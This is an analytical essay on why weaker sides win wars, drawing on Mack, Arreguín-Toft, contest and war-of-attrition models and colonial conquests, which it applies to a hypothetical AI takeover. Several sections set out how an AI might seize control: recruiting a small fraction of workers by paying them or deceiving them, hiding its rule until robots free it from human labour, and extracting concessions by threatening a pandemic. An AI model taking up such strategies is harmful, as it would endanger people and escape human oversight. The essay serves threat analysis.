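A weaker side may also face an opponent that cares as much as it does. Mack made an exception for what he called settler regimes, and named Rhodesia, South Africa and Israel as examples. Like the French settlers in Algeria, the ruling groups there had far more to lose than a distant government did, so Mack thought they would use force with much less restraint. When Rhodesia's white minority declared independence in 1965 to avoid majority rule, Britain protested but did not send troops. Black nationalists then faced an opponent that was much weaker than Britain but, by Mack's argument, more formidable. He regarded such conflicts as essentially civil wars, to which his theory of attrition did not apply.

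He was right that these regimes would be hard to bring down, but two of his three examples have since given up power. Rhodesia's white leaders accepted a settlement in 1979 after years of guerrilla war and international sanctions, and South Africa held its first election open to all races in 1994. Whites in both countries could give up power without being killed, and the Rhodesian settlement reserved seats in parliament for them. They had a lot at stake, but less once they were offered acceptable terms. A regime that expected its people to be killed after a defeat would have had less reason to settle.

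Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 are a different exception, because the Soviet Union's survival was not directly at risk in either. Mack argues that its interests there were still very strong. Czechoslovakia processed Soviet raw materials and lay on a route from western Europe to the Soviet border. Soviet leaders remembered two invasions from the west. They also feared that a successful reform movement would spread to their other satellites, and eventually to the Soviet Union itself.

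Soviet troops put down the Hungarian uprising within about a week of their main assault. The Czechoslovak army did not fight, although civilians went on resisting without weapons. Mack says that both countries lacked one of the conditions for political attrition, because the Soviet Union crushed their resistance too quickly. These cases therefore cannot show whether Moscow stayed because it cared a great deal or because its losses were never large enough to test how much it cared.

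They also don't fit the pattern that Sullivan found. Moscow needed both countries to obey it for years, and it succeeded by installing local leaders who enforced that obedience. One of them, János Kádár, governed Hungary for more than three decades. A strong side that needs a population to comply may not have to win over most people if it can find enough of them to run the country for it.

### The conquest of Mexico

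Colonial conquest is a harder test of the idea that caring more helps the weaker side, because the defenders often had everything at stake and still lost quickly. Mack blames these defeats on the defenders fighting on the invaders' terms, as at Omdurman. The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows that defenders could also lose for other reasons.

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had a population in the millions. Some of the peoples who paid it tribute joined him. Tlaxcala, an independent state that had been at war with the Aztecs for decades, fought Cortés at first and then joined him too. In November he entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs' island capital, and took the emperor Moctezuma prisoner.

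The following June, the city's people drove the invaders out, killing hundreds of Spaniards and many more Tlaxcalans. The survivors fled to Tlaxcala. Some Tlaxcalans wanted to turn on them, which could probably have ended the conquest, but Tlaxcala's rulers sheltered Cortés while he gathered reinforcements. Smallpox, which had arrived with a later Spanish expedition, then reached Tenochtitlan and killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac.

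In 1521, Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan with fewer than a thousand Spaniards, thirteen small warships built for the lake, and tens of thousands of local allies. They cut off the city's food and fresh water. The defenders fought street by street for more than two months, refused repeated offers of terms, and surrendered only after the attackers had starved them and destroyed most of the city.

It is hard to argue that they lost because they cared too little. They lacked the sanctuary that Mack says a weak side needs, because a besieged island city has nowhere to hide an army. They also could not wear down the Spanish public, because most people in Spain would have lost nothing in a stalemate. The crown had not drafted an army or raised a tax for the expedition, which Cortés, his men and private investors had paid for.

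The interests were also less unequal than they look. Spain had little at stake in Mexico, but Cortés had defied the governor of Cuba, who wanted him arrested, and had disabled most of his own ships, so his men had to win or find another way to survive. The Tlaxcalans were fighting a neighbour that had threatened their independence for generations. Mack observes that occupation hurts some groups much more than others, so unity against an invader can always break down. There was hardly any such unity in Mexico, and many who helped the Spaniards could not have known what Spanish rule would mean for them.

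### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecast *AI 2027*, used this history to argue that an AI takeover was less far-fetched than many people assumed. His essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* also covers Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized several important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three men began with tiny forces and understood little about the places they were attacking. Their technology was better than their opponents', but their advantage was smaller than the one industrial armies later had. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with moderate advantages in technology and cunning can sometimes take over a large region quickly. An AI might therefore become dangerous without overwhelming superiority or a large share of the world's resources.

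One objection is that the Spanish conquests owed much to disease. Smallpox killed enormous numbers of people in Mexico, and an epidemic had struck the Inca empire before Pizarro's conquest. This weakens the claim that skill and technology were enough, but does not refute it. Cortés had already captured Moctezuma when smallpox reached the capital, and Albuquerque had no such advantage in Asia. But the Portuguese case, though the least affected by disease, is also the least like a takeover, because taking a port is much less than conquering an empire.

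The role of local allies is a more serious problem. Most of the soldiers who besieged Tenochtitlan were indigenous, and the historian Matthew Restall has criticised accounts that credit the conquest to a handful of Spaniards. If the Tlaxcalans and others were using Cortés against an old enemy, the war looks more like a large coalition defeating an empire than a tiny force doing so. But Spain ended up ruling Mexico, because the newcomers could bring in more people and weapons from overseas while their allies remained divided. This is hardly reassuring for humans facing an AI, since it suggests that a small force may not need much strength of its own if it can join an existing quarrel and end up in control.

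Kokotajlo also chose cases that succeeded. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, of whom four are known to have survived. In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553 and kept much of their territory for another three centuries. They had no capital to besiege or emperor to capture. Failures like these are consistent with Kokotajlo's modest claim that such conquests sometimes happen, but they show that his examples can't be used to estimate how often they do.

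Cortés's situation differs most clearly from an AI's in supplies. His men could eat the food they found, drink from the rivers and recover from minor wounds without help. An AI needs electricity and working computers, and at present people provide both. It might need the help of a large part of a modern economy, whereas Cortés needed the help of some of the local population.

### Whether an AI would need people

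This dependence matters because of Sullivan's distinction. If a takeover required human cooperation, people could defeat it by refusing, and caring more would help them hold out. But refusing would achieve little if the takeover only required that people stop being an obstacle.

European empires differed in how much they needed the people they colonised. Britain governed India with Indian soldiers, clerks and railway workers, so Mohandas Gandhi's non-cooperation campaign of 1920–22 threatened work the government depended on. In Tasmania, British settlers wanted land for sheep and had little use for Aboriginal labour, so the Aboriginal people could gain little by withholding it. They had as much to lose as anyone in India and fought hard, but within about thirty years of the first settlement, colonists had killed many of them, disease had killed others, and the government had begun removing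 the survivors to an island.

An early AI would be closer to Britain's position in India, because it would depend on people to run the power stations, repair the data centres, mine the metals and make the chips. If they all stopped work, the electricity would probably fail within days or weeks, and the computers would then shut down. An AI that killed everyone at this point would also destroy itself. Threats would work poorly against people who preferred anything, even death, to its rule, because killing them would deprive the AI of their labour. This dependence is the strongest reason to think that human resolve could stop a takeover.

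However, the AI would not need everyone. Suppose ten million people could keep its computers running. If 99 per cent of the world's population refused to help, the remaining 1 per cent would still be eight times as many as it needed. The AI could pay these people, lie about who they were working for, or promise them a better position than their rivals. Some might cooperate because they did not believe a takeover was under way. Only refusals by people with particular skills, such as engineers in power stations and chip factories, would matter. A strike in the power stations would hurt the AI at once, but one in the chip factories might take years to do so, because existing computers would keep working until they wore out.

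People's willingness to cooperate would also depend on how they expected to be treated. If they expected to die under AI rule, they would have little reason to keep the AI's machines running. An AI that needed their work would do better to make its rule look bearable or hide it altogether. Many people might then decide, as in occupied Europe, to go along with it rather than join a resistance they thought hopeless.

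Robots would gradually change this. An AI might first use them to maintain data centres and power lines, while relying on people to run mines and factories. It would become independent only when its machines could produce everything they needed, including more machines. Until then, human workers could cripple it by withholding a few essential parts. After that, it could treat people as the settlers in Tasmania had treated the Aboriginal people. An AI that understood this would have a strong reason to cooperate with humans until it no longer needed them.

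Humans would have a similar choice of aims. Getting a rebellious AI to obey and return to work would require its compliance, so it could defeat them by holding out. Its resolve would not help it if they only wanted to switch it off, had found every copy and could reach the machines. While people still control the power supply, they may have a better chance of shutting such an AI down by force than of making it give in.

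## How much power extra resolve can offset

Past wars suggest that caring more can make up for some disadvantage in power, but they don't show how much. Simple mathematical models of conflict give definite answers, but only under their own assumptions. Nobody knows the right numbers for a conflict between humans and an AI, so the numbers below are invented. They can still help show what else has to be true for the side with more at stake to win.

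### A contest of effort

In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock modeled lobbying as a lottery in which each side buys as many tickets as it likes and gets no refunds. A side that values the prize more buys more tickets, but each extra ticket adds less to its chance of winning, so at some point it stops. Biologists use this model too. According to *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression*, almost all models of evolutionary conflict divide a competitor's effort by the total or average effort of all the competitors.

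A capable AI would get more out of each unit of effort than humans would. Epstein and Mealem, in *Who Gains from Information Asymmetry?*, study contests in which the players differ in this way. Suppose each unit of the AI's effort counts as much as k units of human effort, while a unit costs both sides the same. If humans put in x and the AI puts in y, the human chance of winning is

x ÷ (x + k·y)

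Let Vh be the human stake and Va the AI's. Each side chooses the effort that maximises its stake times its chance of winning, minus what it spends. At that point, one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings:

humans: Vh · k·y ÷ (x + k·y)² = 1

AI: Va · k·x ÷ (x + k·y)² = 1

Setting the two left-hand sides equal gives Vh·y = Va·x, which means that the two sides' efforts are in the same proportion as their stakes. Putting this back into the first formula gives

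human chance of winning = Vh ÷ (Vh + k·Va)

If the AI is ten times as effective as humans (k = 10) and humans care twice as much, humans win 17 per cent of the time. If they care ten times as much, they win 50 per cent. Against an AI that is a hundred times as effective, caring ten times as much gives them only a 9 per cent chance. Caring more therefore helps the weaker side in this model, and multiplying the stake offsets an equal multiplication of the opponent's effectiveness. Whether it helps enough depends on k, which could keep growing as the AI improved.

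A stronger opponent also makes it less worthwhile to try. With stakes of 100 and 10 and k = 10, humans spend 25. When k rises to 100, they spend only about 8, although they care as much as before. Economists have found similar discouragement in contests that the side with the greater effort always wins, where total spending falls as one contestant values the prize more. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) shows that this result depends on the contestants knowing each other's stakes.

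People fighting for survival might not hold back like this, since resources they saved would be worth little to them after a defeat. But they could still spend only what they had. Suppose the stakes are 100 for humans and 10 for the AI, k = 10, and humans can spend at most 5 instead of the 25 they would choose. If the AI makes its best reply, their chance of winning falls from 50 to 22 per cent. In general, if E is the most they can spend, their chance is the square root of E ÷ (k·Va). This formula doesn't include the human stake, so raising that stake from 100 to 1,000 would leave their chance at 22 per cent. Without the limit, the same increase would raise it from 50 to 91 per cent.

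The defenders of Tenochtitlan were in this position once they ran out of food and water. A limit can also hurt the AI. If it could spend only 0.5 and humans had no limit, the humans' chance of winning would rise to 78 per cent. An early AI with few computers and no factories might lose for this reason, however well it used what it had.

The model assumes the AI has already decided to fight, and treats the conflict as one contest rather than many at once. It also leaves out time, which mattered a great deal in Algeria and Vietnam.

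### A war of attrition

In a war of attrition, both sides suffer steady losses for as long as the contest lasts, and the side that holds out longer wins the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith developed the model in the 1970s to explain contests in which animals display or fight until one retreats.

Myatt (2005) notes in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* that only the ratio of a player's stake to its rate of loss matters to that player. Suppose humans have a stake of 100 and lose 20 a month, while the AI has a stake of 10 and loses 1 a month. Humans have lost as much as the prize is worth to them after five months, and the AI has after ten. If the side with the higher ratio prevails, the AI outlasts humans even though it cares only a tenth as much. To reverse this, humans would have to cut their own losses below 10 a month or raise the AI's above 2.

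The side with the higher ratio is not certain to win, because each side's best choice depends on when it expects the other to quit. A side that is sure its opponent will never quit should leave at once, whatever its own ratio. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, found that when animals can tell perfectly who holds which role, such as owner or intruder, a population could settle into a pattern where either role consistently wins.

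Geoffrey Parker, who had watched male dung flies fight over females, thought real contests usually went to the side with more to gain or less to lose. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein explain how evolution could produce this result. If every animal follows the convention about who wins, none of them fight, and nothing tests how long the supposed winner would hold out. But animals occasionally mistake their roles and fight, so natural selection adjusts how long they persist. Eventually the only stable rule is to fight when one's potential gain, relative to one's losses from fighting, is higher than the opponent's, and to retreat otherwise.

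In *The asymmetric war of attrition*, Hammerstein and Parker (1982) analyzed contests in which contestants occasionally misjudge which role they are in. Their result depends on these mistakes and on each role's stake and costs being common knowledge. Humans and an AI might not know each other's stakes even roughly. They would also have no long series of earlier contests to weed out worse strategies.

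If both sides know all the numbers and neither makes mistakes, the model has another solution, in which the side with the higher ratio of prize to monthly loss gives up faster. Each side quits at random, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between staying and leaving. Humans lose 20 a month for a prize worth 100, so they will stay only if the AI has about a 20 per cent chance of quitting each month. The AI loses 1 a month for a prize worth 10, so it will stay if humans have about a 10 per cent chance of quitting each month. The AI therefore quits twice as fast, and humans win two contests out of three. Neither side gains anything on average, because its expected losses equal its expected winnings.

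Myatt calls this solution "quirky". He cites Lewis Kornhauser, Ariel Rubinstein and Charles Wilson, who were troubled by it in 1989 and suggested that the weaker player should concede immediately. They got that result by adding a small chance that each side is a kind that never gives up. The longer a side stays, the more likely it seems to be that kind. In the example, an ordinary AI would be expected to quit twice as fast as humans, so by staying it would convince humans that it never quits in half the time they would need to convince it of the same. Humans can foresee this, so if each side has a 1 per cent chance of being the kind that never quits, the overall probability that humans give up at the very start, counting both ordinary and stubborn ones, is 90 per cent.

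In the same calculation, humans could offset a lower ratio by convincing the AI that they might never give up. If the AI thought there was a 10 per cent chance of this, while the chance that the AI itself would never give up stayed at 1 per cent, neither side would give up at the start. If the AI put the chance for humans at 20 per cent instead, it would give up at the start with a probability of 75 per cent. Convincing an opponent that you cannot surrender can therefore help more than having a higher stake.

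Beliefs matter even more when each side knows only its own stake. Myatt finds that the side that seems weaker beforehand almost always quits immediately, even if it actually values the prize more. People who cared enormously would therefore gain little from it if the AI expected them not to care. He concludes that players have a reason to look as though they care, which may help them more than actually caring. But the result also implies that wars of attrition should end as soon as they begin, and the Vietnam War lasted for years. Myatt accepts that the weaker side exits quickly rather than instantly when there is more than a tiny chance that a player will never quit, and that closely matched sides do fight.

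Private stakes can also leave the outcome undetermined. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, show that they allow a continuous range of solutions, and that a difference as irrelevant as colour could decide which side is aggressive. They suggest that a small chance of an enraged animal fighting to the death would leave only one solution. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, argue that this remedy works only if stakes have an upper limit. Without one, even if both sides' stakes came from the same distribution, one side could have to care three times as much as the other to win. In one of their examples, that side would win a quarter of contests. An equally valid solution reverses the advantage. The theory may therefore predict least when people put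 no upper limit on the value of humanity's survival.

Data on real wars do not settle which version is right. *What Determines the Duration of War?* (Briffa, 2014) used a method from research on animal fights to study 44 wars between pairs of states from 1823 to 2003. Wars lasted longer when either the winner or the loser was more powerful. This fits the idea that each side fights until it reaches its own limit. If weaker states instead gave up once they learned they were weaker, wars with more powerful winners should have been shorter. However, Briffa measured power rather than stakes, and left out wars that ended in stalemate.

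An AI that humans could not defeat would not be certain to win either. Asako's *One-Sided Games in a War of Attrition* models a contest in which only one side can be forced to capitulate. The other side may still give up if it is unsure how robust its opponent is. An AI that humans could not destroy might do the same, but only if it lost something by continuing.

### When the poorer side gains

Hirshleifer (1991) pointed out in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, even though one might expect the strong to grow steadily stronger. His explanation is that the weaker side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into the conflict.

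Suppose two sides start with 150 and 50 units of resources. Each decides how much to spend on fighting and how much on production. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, which they divide in proportion to how much each spent on fighting. Each side's best choice is to spend 50 on fighting. This takes everything the poorer side has and leaves the richer side with 100 for production. They split the 100 equally, so the richer side's three-to-one advantage disappears.

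The richer side could take a larger share by spending more on fighting, but that would shrink the total to be divided, most of which it produces itself. The poorer side has little production to give up and gains mainly from what its rival makes. Even a side that starts with 20 units against 180 would narrow the gap from nine to one to about two to one.

The outcome changes when small differences in fighting effort have large effects, which Hirshleifer calls the decisiveness of conflict. In the example, a side that spends twice as much as its rival gets two-thirds of the pot. If shares instead depend on the fourth power of spending, that side gets 94 per cent. Under this second rule, with 150 units against 50, the poorer side still spends everything on fighting, but the richer side now spends about 69 and takes 79 per cent of the pot. Its advantage grows from 3 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1. Hirshleifer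 concluded that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only when conflict is decisive enough.

Low decisiveness would also help humans in Tullock's contest. They had a 9 per cent chance of winning when the AI was a hundred times as effective and humans cared ten times as much. Their chance would be 24 per cent if chances depended on the square root of each side's effective effort. But an AI takeover might be more decisive than a long struggle over shares of income, because a successful takeover could leave humans with no say in how much they kept.

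The paradox is also limited in what it can tell us about war. *The Costs of Conflict* points out that in Hirshleifer's models one side takes from the other without any battle, so the conflict destroys nothing. A real war could destroy the production that the poorer side hoped to share.

It is also unclear which side the paradox of power would favour. An early AI would be much poorer than humanity and might have no better use for its computers, while people would still have to grow food, run hospitals and look after children. If the AI therefore devoted nearly all its resources to the conflict and humans only a fraction of theirs, the paradox would favour the AI even though humans cared more.

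### Running for one's life

Biologists have an argument for why the side with more at stake should win. In 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called it the life-dinner principle, after one of Aesop's fables. A rabbit outruns a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox that loses a race can still have cubs, but a rabbit that loses one never breeds again. Over many generations, natural selection should therefore improve rabbits' ability to escape more than foxes' ability to catch them.

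The principle is about inherited ability, so it does not imply that any particular rabbit wins by trying harder. Rabbits are fast because slower ones left fewer descendants. Humanity has no comparable history of takeover attempts, and it might get no chance to adapt after losing one.

The biologist Peter Abrams argued in 1986 that the imbalance does not follow even for predators and prey. How strongly selection favours speed depends on how many more offspring a slightly faster animal leaves over its lifetime, which can't be determined from what it loses in one failed chase. A fox hunts again and again, and one that keeps failing starves. Rabbits may die mostly of disease or cold, in which case extra speed would add little to the number of young they leave.

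Sometimes the intruder has more to lose than its victims, as Dawkins and Krebs recognised. A cuckoo chick dies if its hosts throw it out of the nest, whereas hosts that are fooled lose one brood and can often breed again.

Prey can raise the stakes for a predator by being dangerous. Edmund Brodie Jr. and Edmund Brodie III made this point in 1999 about the rough-skinned newt of western North America, whose poison can kill most animals that eat it. A garter snake that attacks one risks its life for a meal, and some populations of these snakes have evolved strong resistance. Later fieldwork found places where the snakes' resistance was far too strong for the local newts' poison to overcome, even though the newts had their lives at stake.

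### Having more to lose

Caring more also gives an opponent more ways to do harm. Suppose humans' stake in a war of attrition is the lives they would save by winning, and their monthly loss is the lives lost while it goes on. If they came to care twice as much about human life, their stake would rise from 100 to 200, but their monthly loss would rise from 20 to 40. The ratio of stake to monthly loss would still be five, and the AI would outlast them as before. In this model, caring more helps only when it raises the stake by a larger proportion than the monthly loss.

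In May 1940, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and Germany threatened to do the same to Utrecht. The Dutch commander surrendered, although much of his army could still fight. His military position was already poor, but the threat to civilians gave him a strong reason to stop at once. The Dutch had their independence at stake, which by Mack's argument should have made them hard to wear down, but they also wanted to protect the people in their cities.

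Suppose humans and an AI are bargaining over how to divide something worth 100 to each of them, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. If a war would do 30 worth of harm to humans and 2 to the AI, humans can expect 20 from fighting, which is their average winnings of 50 minus the harm of 30. They would do better to accept anything above 20, so an AI that made the first offer could demand almost 80. If a war would do only 2 worth of harm to humans, the AI could demand no more than 52. Humans have the same chance of winning in both cases, and they get less in the first only because war would hurt them more.

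Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, explain why such threats are risky for the side that makes them. A side that does not know how much its opponent would suffer in a war may demand too much and end up fighting. When both sides know the balance of power, splitting what they dispute in proportion to their military strength would leave each better off than war, but the side that moves first may gamble on getting more.

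Threats would not work on people who expected to die under AI rule anyway. But an AI could get around this by asking for something small, such as access to another data centre, and threatening something terrible, such as a pandemic, if refused. The people who cared most about human life might be the most willing to agree.

Each concession could also make the next threat stronger. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so gave them the means to come back. They note that a government may prefer war to paying when wealth brings power and the side being paid cannot commit itself to peace. A series of short-term deals can sometimes avoid war if power grows gradually with wealth and the side being paid can commit itself at least briefly. An AI that gained a decisive advantage from a single concession would not meet the first condition,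 and humans would need a way to check that it met the second.

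## Fighting on different strategic terms

In the models so far, each side chooses how much to put into a conflict but not how to fight it. Arreguín-Toft argues that strategy, meaning a side's plan for using its armed forces, is a better predictor of who wins than the gap in power or the gap in stakes.

To keep the theory simple, he assumes that the strong side attacks and the weak side defends, and he gives each two strategies. The strong side can make a direct attack, trying to destroy the enemy's army or capture something the enemy must defend, such as a capital city. Or it can use what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly by killing, torturing or imprisoning civilians. The weak side can choose direct defence, using its army to stop the attack, or guerrilla warfare, avoiding battle and using up the attacker's soldiers, supplies and, above all, time.

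Direct attack and direct defence aim at the enemy's capacity to fight, while guerrilla warfare and barbarism, the indirect approaches, aim mainly at its will. Arreguín-Toft also counts blitzkrieg as direct, because although the tanks drive round the enemy's army, the purpose is to leave that army unable to fight.

He predicts a winner for each pairing:

| | Weak side uses direct defence | Weak side uses guerrilla warfare |
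|---|---|---|
| **Strong side uses direct attack** | Strong side wins quickly | Weak side wins |
| **Strong side uses barbarism** | Weak side wins | Strong side wins |

When two regular armies meet, both sides agree on what counts as losing, and the larger army should win quickly. Guerrillas avoid the battles a regular army trained for. The army shells the places where it thinks they are, killing bystanders and giving survivors a reason to join the resistance. Bombing the civilians behind a regular army also tends to strengthen their will to resist, as German bombing did in London, though the Dutch surrender after Rotterdam shows that it can work. Barbarism, or deliberately attacking civilians, works better against guerrillas because they depend on civilians for food, information and recruits, and an attacker can kill or imprison civilians without first finding the guerrillas.

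The weak side therefore gains from a strategy mismatch, in which one side uses a direct approach and the other an indirect one. The ability to destroy anything it finds is of little use to an army that can't find its enemy. Leaders with an overwhelming advantage have usually promised a quick victory. When it doesn't come, they must either escalate, which makes the war more expensive, or look incompetent. They may also turn to barbarism to spare their own soldiers, which risks protests at home and intervention from abroad. The strong side's political will to fight then begins to wear down. Arreguín-Toft accepts Mack's account of how strong sides give up, but thinks it applies only when victory takes longer than they expected.

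### The test

Arreguín-Toft read the history of each of the 200 wars on his list and was able to record both sides' strategies for 173 of them. The win rates below come from his book, and the average war lengths come from his 2001 article, whose data end in 1998.

| | Wars | Strong side won | Weak side won | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 151 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 2.69 years |
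| Strategy mismatch | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% | 4.86 years |

The pattern matches his prediction. In the article, which has almost identical win rates, he calculated that a gap this large would appear less than one time in a thousand if strategy made no difference.

The main result depends on just 22 wars, of which the weak side won 14. If they were a random sample, the weak side's true rate of winning mismatched wars could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 80 per cent. Changing the outcome recorded for one war would also shift the win rate by four or five percentage points, and some of the recorded outcomes are doubtful. Arreguín-Toft counts East Timor in 1974–75 as a weak-side win, though Indonesia invaded in December 1975 and stayed until 1999. He also counts the Tamil rebellion in Sri Lanka as a weak-side win that ended in 1990, though the fighting went on until 2009, when the army destroyed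 the rebels.

He counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, which makes this problem worse. Mismatched wars last longer, so they are more likely to be unfinished when a researcher scores them, and counting them this way adds weak-side wins where the theory predicts them. Still, if both doubtful results were reversed, the weak side would have won 12 of the 22 mismatched wars, or 55 per cent, more than twice its rate in other wars.

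Another difficulty is that 39 of the 173 wars involved more than one pairing of strategies. When the pairings followed one another, Arreguín-Toft used the last to represent the whole war. When they happened at the same time, he judged which mattered most. In Vietnam he found four:

- The United States bombed North Vietnam, which defended itself with fighters and missiles. This was barbarism against direct defence, and the bombing failed.
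- In battles between regular units, American forces won.
- American search-and-destroy missions, a direct attack, failed against the guerrillas in the South.
- The Phoenix programme, which hunted down and killed guerrilla leaders, did them severe damage. He counts this as a mild form of barbarism.

All four results fit the theory, but they put neither side ahead. Arreguín-Toft decided that the direct attack on the guerrillas had settled the war, and in a note he described the war as a mismatch, but his published list of cases marks it as a same-approach war. Moving it would barely change the totals, but the case shows how much depends on one person's judgement.

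He also scored each pairing separately and found a sharper contrast. The weak side won 78.4 per cent of the mismatched pairings and 23.1 per cent of the others. Scoring this way avoids giving a long war a single label, but whoever decides who won each part already knows how the war ended.

The definition of barbarism also makes one of his predictions partly circular. A bombing campaign that kills civilians without aiming at them counts as barbarism only if the attacker continues after its own assessments cast serious doubt on whether the bombing works. A similar campaign that succeeded might count as a direct attack, so it is not very surprising that bombing classed as barbarism usually fails.

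### Wins that the theory does not explain

By the percentages in the table, weak sides won 49 of the 173 wars, 35 of them without a mismatch. Even if the theory is right about mismatches, it leaves more than two-thirds of these victories unexplained.

Some of the 35 were victories in regular battle. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and Japan defeated Russia in 1904–05. The 35 also include the French defeats in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan, which Arreguín-Toft classifies as same-approach wars. These are among the best-known victories over great powers in which guerrillas took part, and his classification makes them exceptions to his theory.

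Adrien Schu, who reviewed the book for IRSEM, a French military research institute, presses this point. In Afghanistan, the Soviet army turned to barbarism after its regular operations failed. It badly hurt many of the resistance groups but withdrew without winning. Arreguín-Toft accepts that Afghanistan is a counterexample but does not think it refutes the theory. Schu also argues that if the communists in Vietnam were militarily beaten by 1969, as Arreguín-Toft believes, then each side's will to continue decided the war, which is close to Mack's argument.

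The theory also explains little of the rise in weak-side wins since 1800. Mismatches grew from 5.9 per cent of asymmetric wars in 1800–49 to 22.2 per cent in 1950–98. Arreguín-Toft attributes this to weaker sides copying Mao's guerrilla methods after 1945 while the great powers prepared for tank battles in Europe. But if the win rates in the table had held throughout, the growth in mismatches would have raised the weak side's share of victories by only about 7 percentage points, and the actual rise was 39. Schu found that in wars without a mismatch, the weak side's share of wins still rose from 7 per cent in 1800–49 to 32 per cent in 1950–2003, so something else was helping weak sides whichever strategies they used.

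### Why strategy and resolve are hard to separate

Sides choose their strategies, and whatever influences the choice may also influence who wins. People who live in mountains can fight as guerrillas more easily than people who live on a plain, but mountains are also harder for a regular army to conquer. A comparison of win rates could therefore make guerrilla warfare look more effective than it is, because the terrain contributed to some of the wins.

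Resolve may have a similar effect. Guerrillas can't hold ground, so they leave their farms, families and holy places in the enemy's hands. After the Prussians and their German allies destroyed a French army at Sedan in 1870, French leaders considered a guerrilla war. Arreguín-Toft thinks they had both the terrain and the popular support for one, but they surrendered when they faced losing Paris. If only sides with very high resolve will accept these losses, wars with mismatched strategies will include unusually many determined defenders. Some of the success that Arreguín-Toft credits to strategy may then be due to resolve, as Mack argued.

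The best way to separate the effects of strategy and resolve would be to find a side that changed its strategy while its stake stayed roughly the same. The Taliban are one example. In 2001 they tried to hold front lines and cities against American air power and local ground forces, and lost them all in about two months. According to the publisher's summary of his book, Arreguín-Toft's theory can explain this quick American victory. The Taliban then regrouped in Pakistan, fought as guerrillas, and returned to Kabul in 2021. They probably cared as much about ruling Afghanistan in 2001 as they did later, so resolve alone cannot explain why they lost the first time and won the second.

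But the American aim had also changed, from removing a government to getting Afghans to support a new one. By Sullivan's reasoning, that change would have made the later war harder to win whatever the Taliban did.

### Mechanised armies and foreign help

Other researchers, using their own lists of wars, have found a similar decline in the success of strong sides. Enterline and Magagnoli, in *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, examined 66 campaigns by foreign powers against insurgents. The foreign power succeeded militarily in 72 per cent of the campaigns before 1946 and 48 per cent of those after. This confirms that such wars became harder for foreign powers to win, but it doesn't show that strategy mismatches were the reason.

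*Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, argues that armies became worse at fighting insurgents after the First World War because soldiers who depend on vehicles learn too little about the people around them. A nineteenth-century column that bought or seized its food locally had to deal with villagers every day. A mechanised unit brings its fuel and food from a base and can drive through a village without speaking to anyone. Without that contact, it can't tell insurgents from bystanders, so it punishes the wrong people and makes new enemies.

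Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that states were more likely to lose when their armies were more mechanised, when they were foreign occupiers, and when the insurgents had outside support. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04, one much more mechanised than the other. Their data cover many more guerrilla wars than Arreguín-Toft's 22 mismatches. But mechanised armies tend to belong to modern states, whose wars differ from earlier ones in other ways that statistical controls may not fully account for.

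Jeffrey Record, an American defence scholar, stressed outside support in his 2006 Parameters article *External Assistance*. According to a review in Small Wars Journal, his book *Beating Goliath* concludes that weak-side victories almost always depend on some combination of stronger political will, better strategy and foreign help. He says outside assistance often helps make victory possible but does not guarantee it. The book's conclusion is sensible but hard to test, because almost any victory would fit some combination of the three.

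Researchers disagree about how much foreign help matters. Reider's *External Support to Insurgencies* (2014) reviewed earlier research and found that most scholars who had compared several insurgencies considered foreign help critical and sometimes decisive. But the Dupuy Institute's *Third-Party Insurgencies* (2016) analyzed 89 cases and found that the level of outside support was not a primary driver of insurgent success. Part of the disagreement may come from treating all support alike. Byman, Chalk and colleagues, in *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, note that some kinds of support allow insurgents to survive a ferocious attack or a loss of popularity, while others contribute far less. Foreign governments also choose whom to help, so their support will look more useful than it was if they back rebels who were going to win anyway, and less useful if they rescue desperate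 ones.

Arreguín-Toft checked whether foreign help could account for his result. He found that among weak sides that received none, those in mismatched wars were still three times as likely to win. However, his check covered only help short of fighting, and in three of the 14 mismatched wars that the weak side won, great powers fought the same enemy. British, French and Russian warships destroyed the Ottoman and Egyptian fleet during the Greek War of Independence. The United States defeated Spain while Filipinos were rebelling against Spanish rule. The Arab Revolt of 1916–18 drew off Ottoman troops who were also facing a British army. None of these wars is good evidence that a weak side can win by strategy alone.

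Humanity as a whole could not expect this kind of help against an AI, because there would be no foreign power to send a fleet. The only possible outside ally would be another AI, which might have its own aims.

### What guerrillas need

Arreguín-Toft says a guerrilla force needs two things. The first is sanctuary, which may be physical or political, such as a weakly guarded border with a friendly country. The second is a population willing to supply food, information and new fighters. He also says guerrilla warfare requires some restraint from the attacker, because the fighters leave the people they depend on unprotected. If the attacker is or becomes willing to destroy those people, the strategy may bring the defenders more losses than they can bear.

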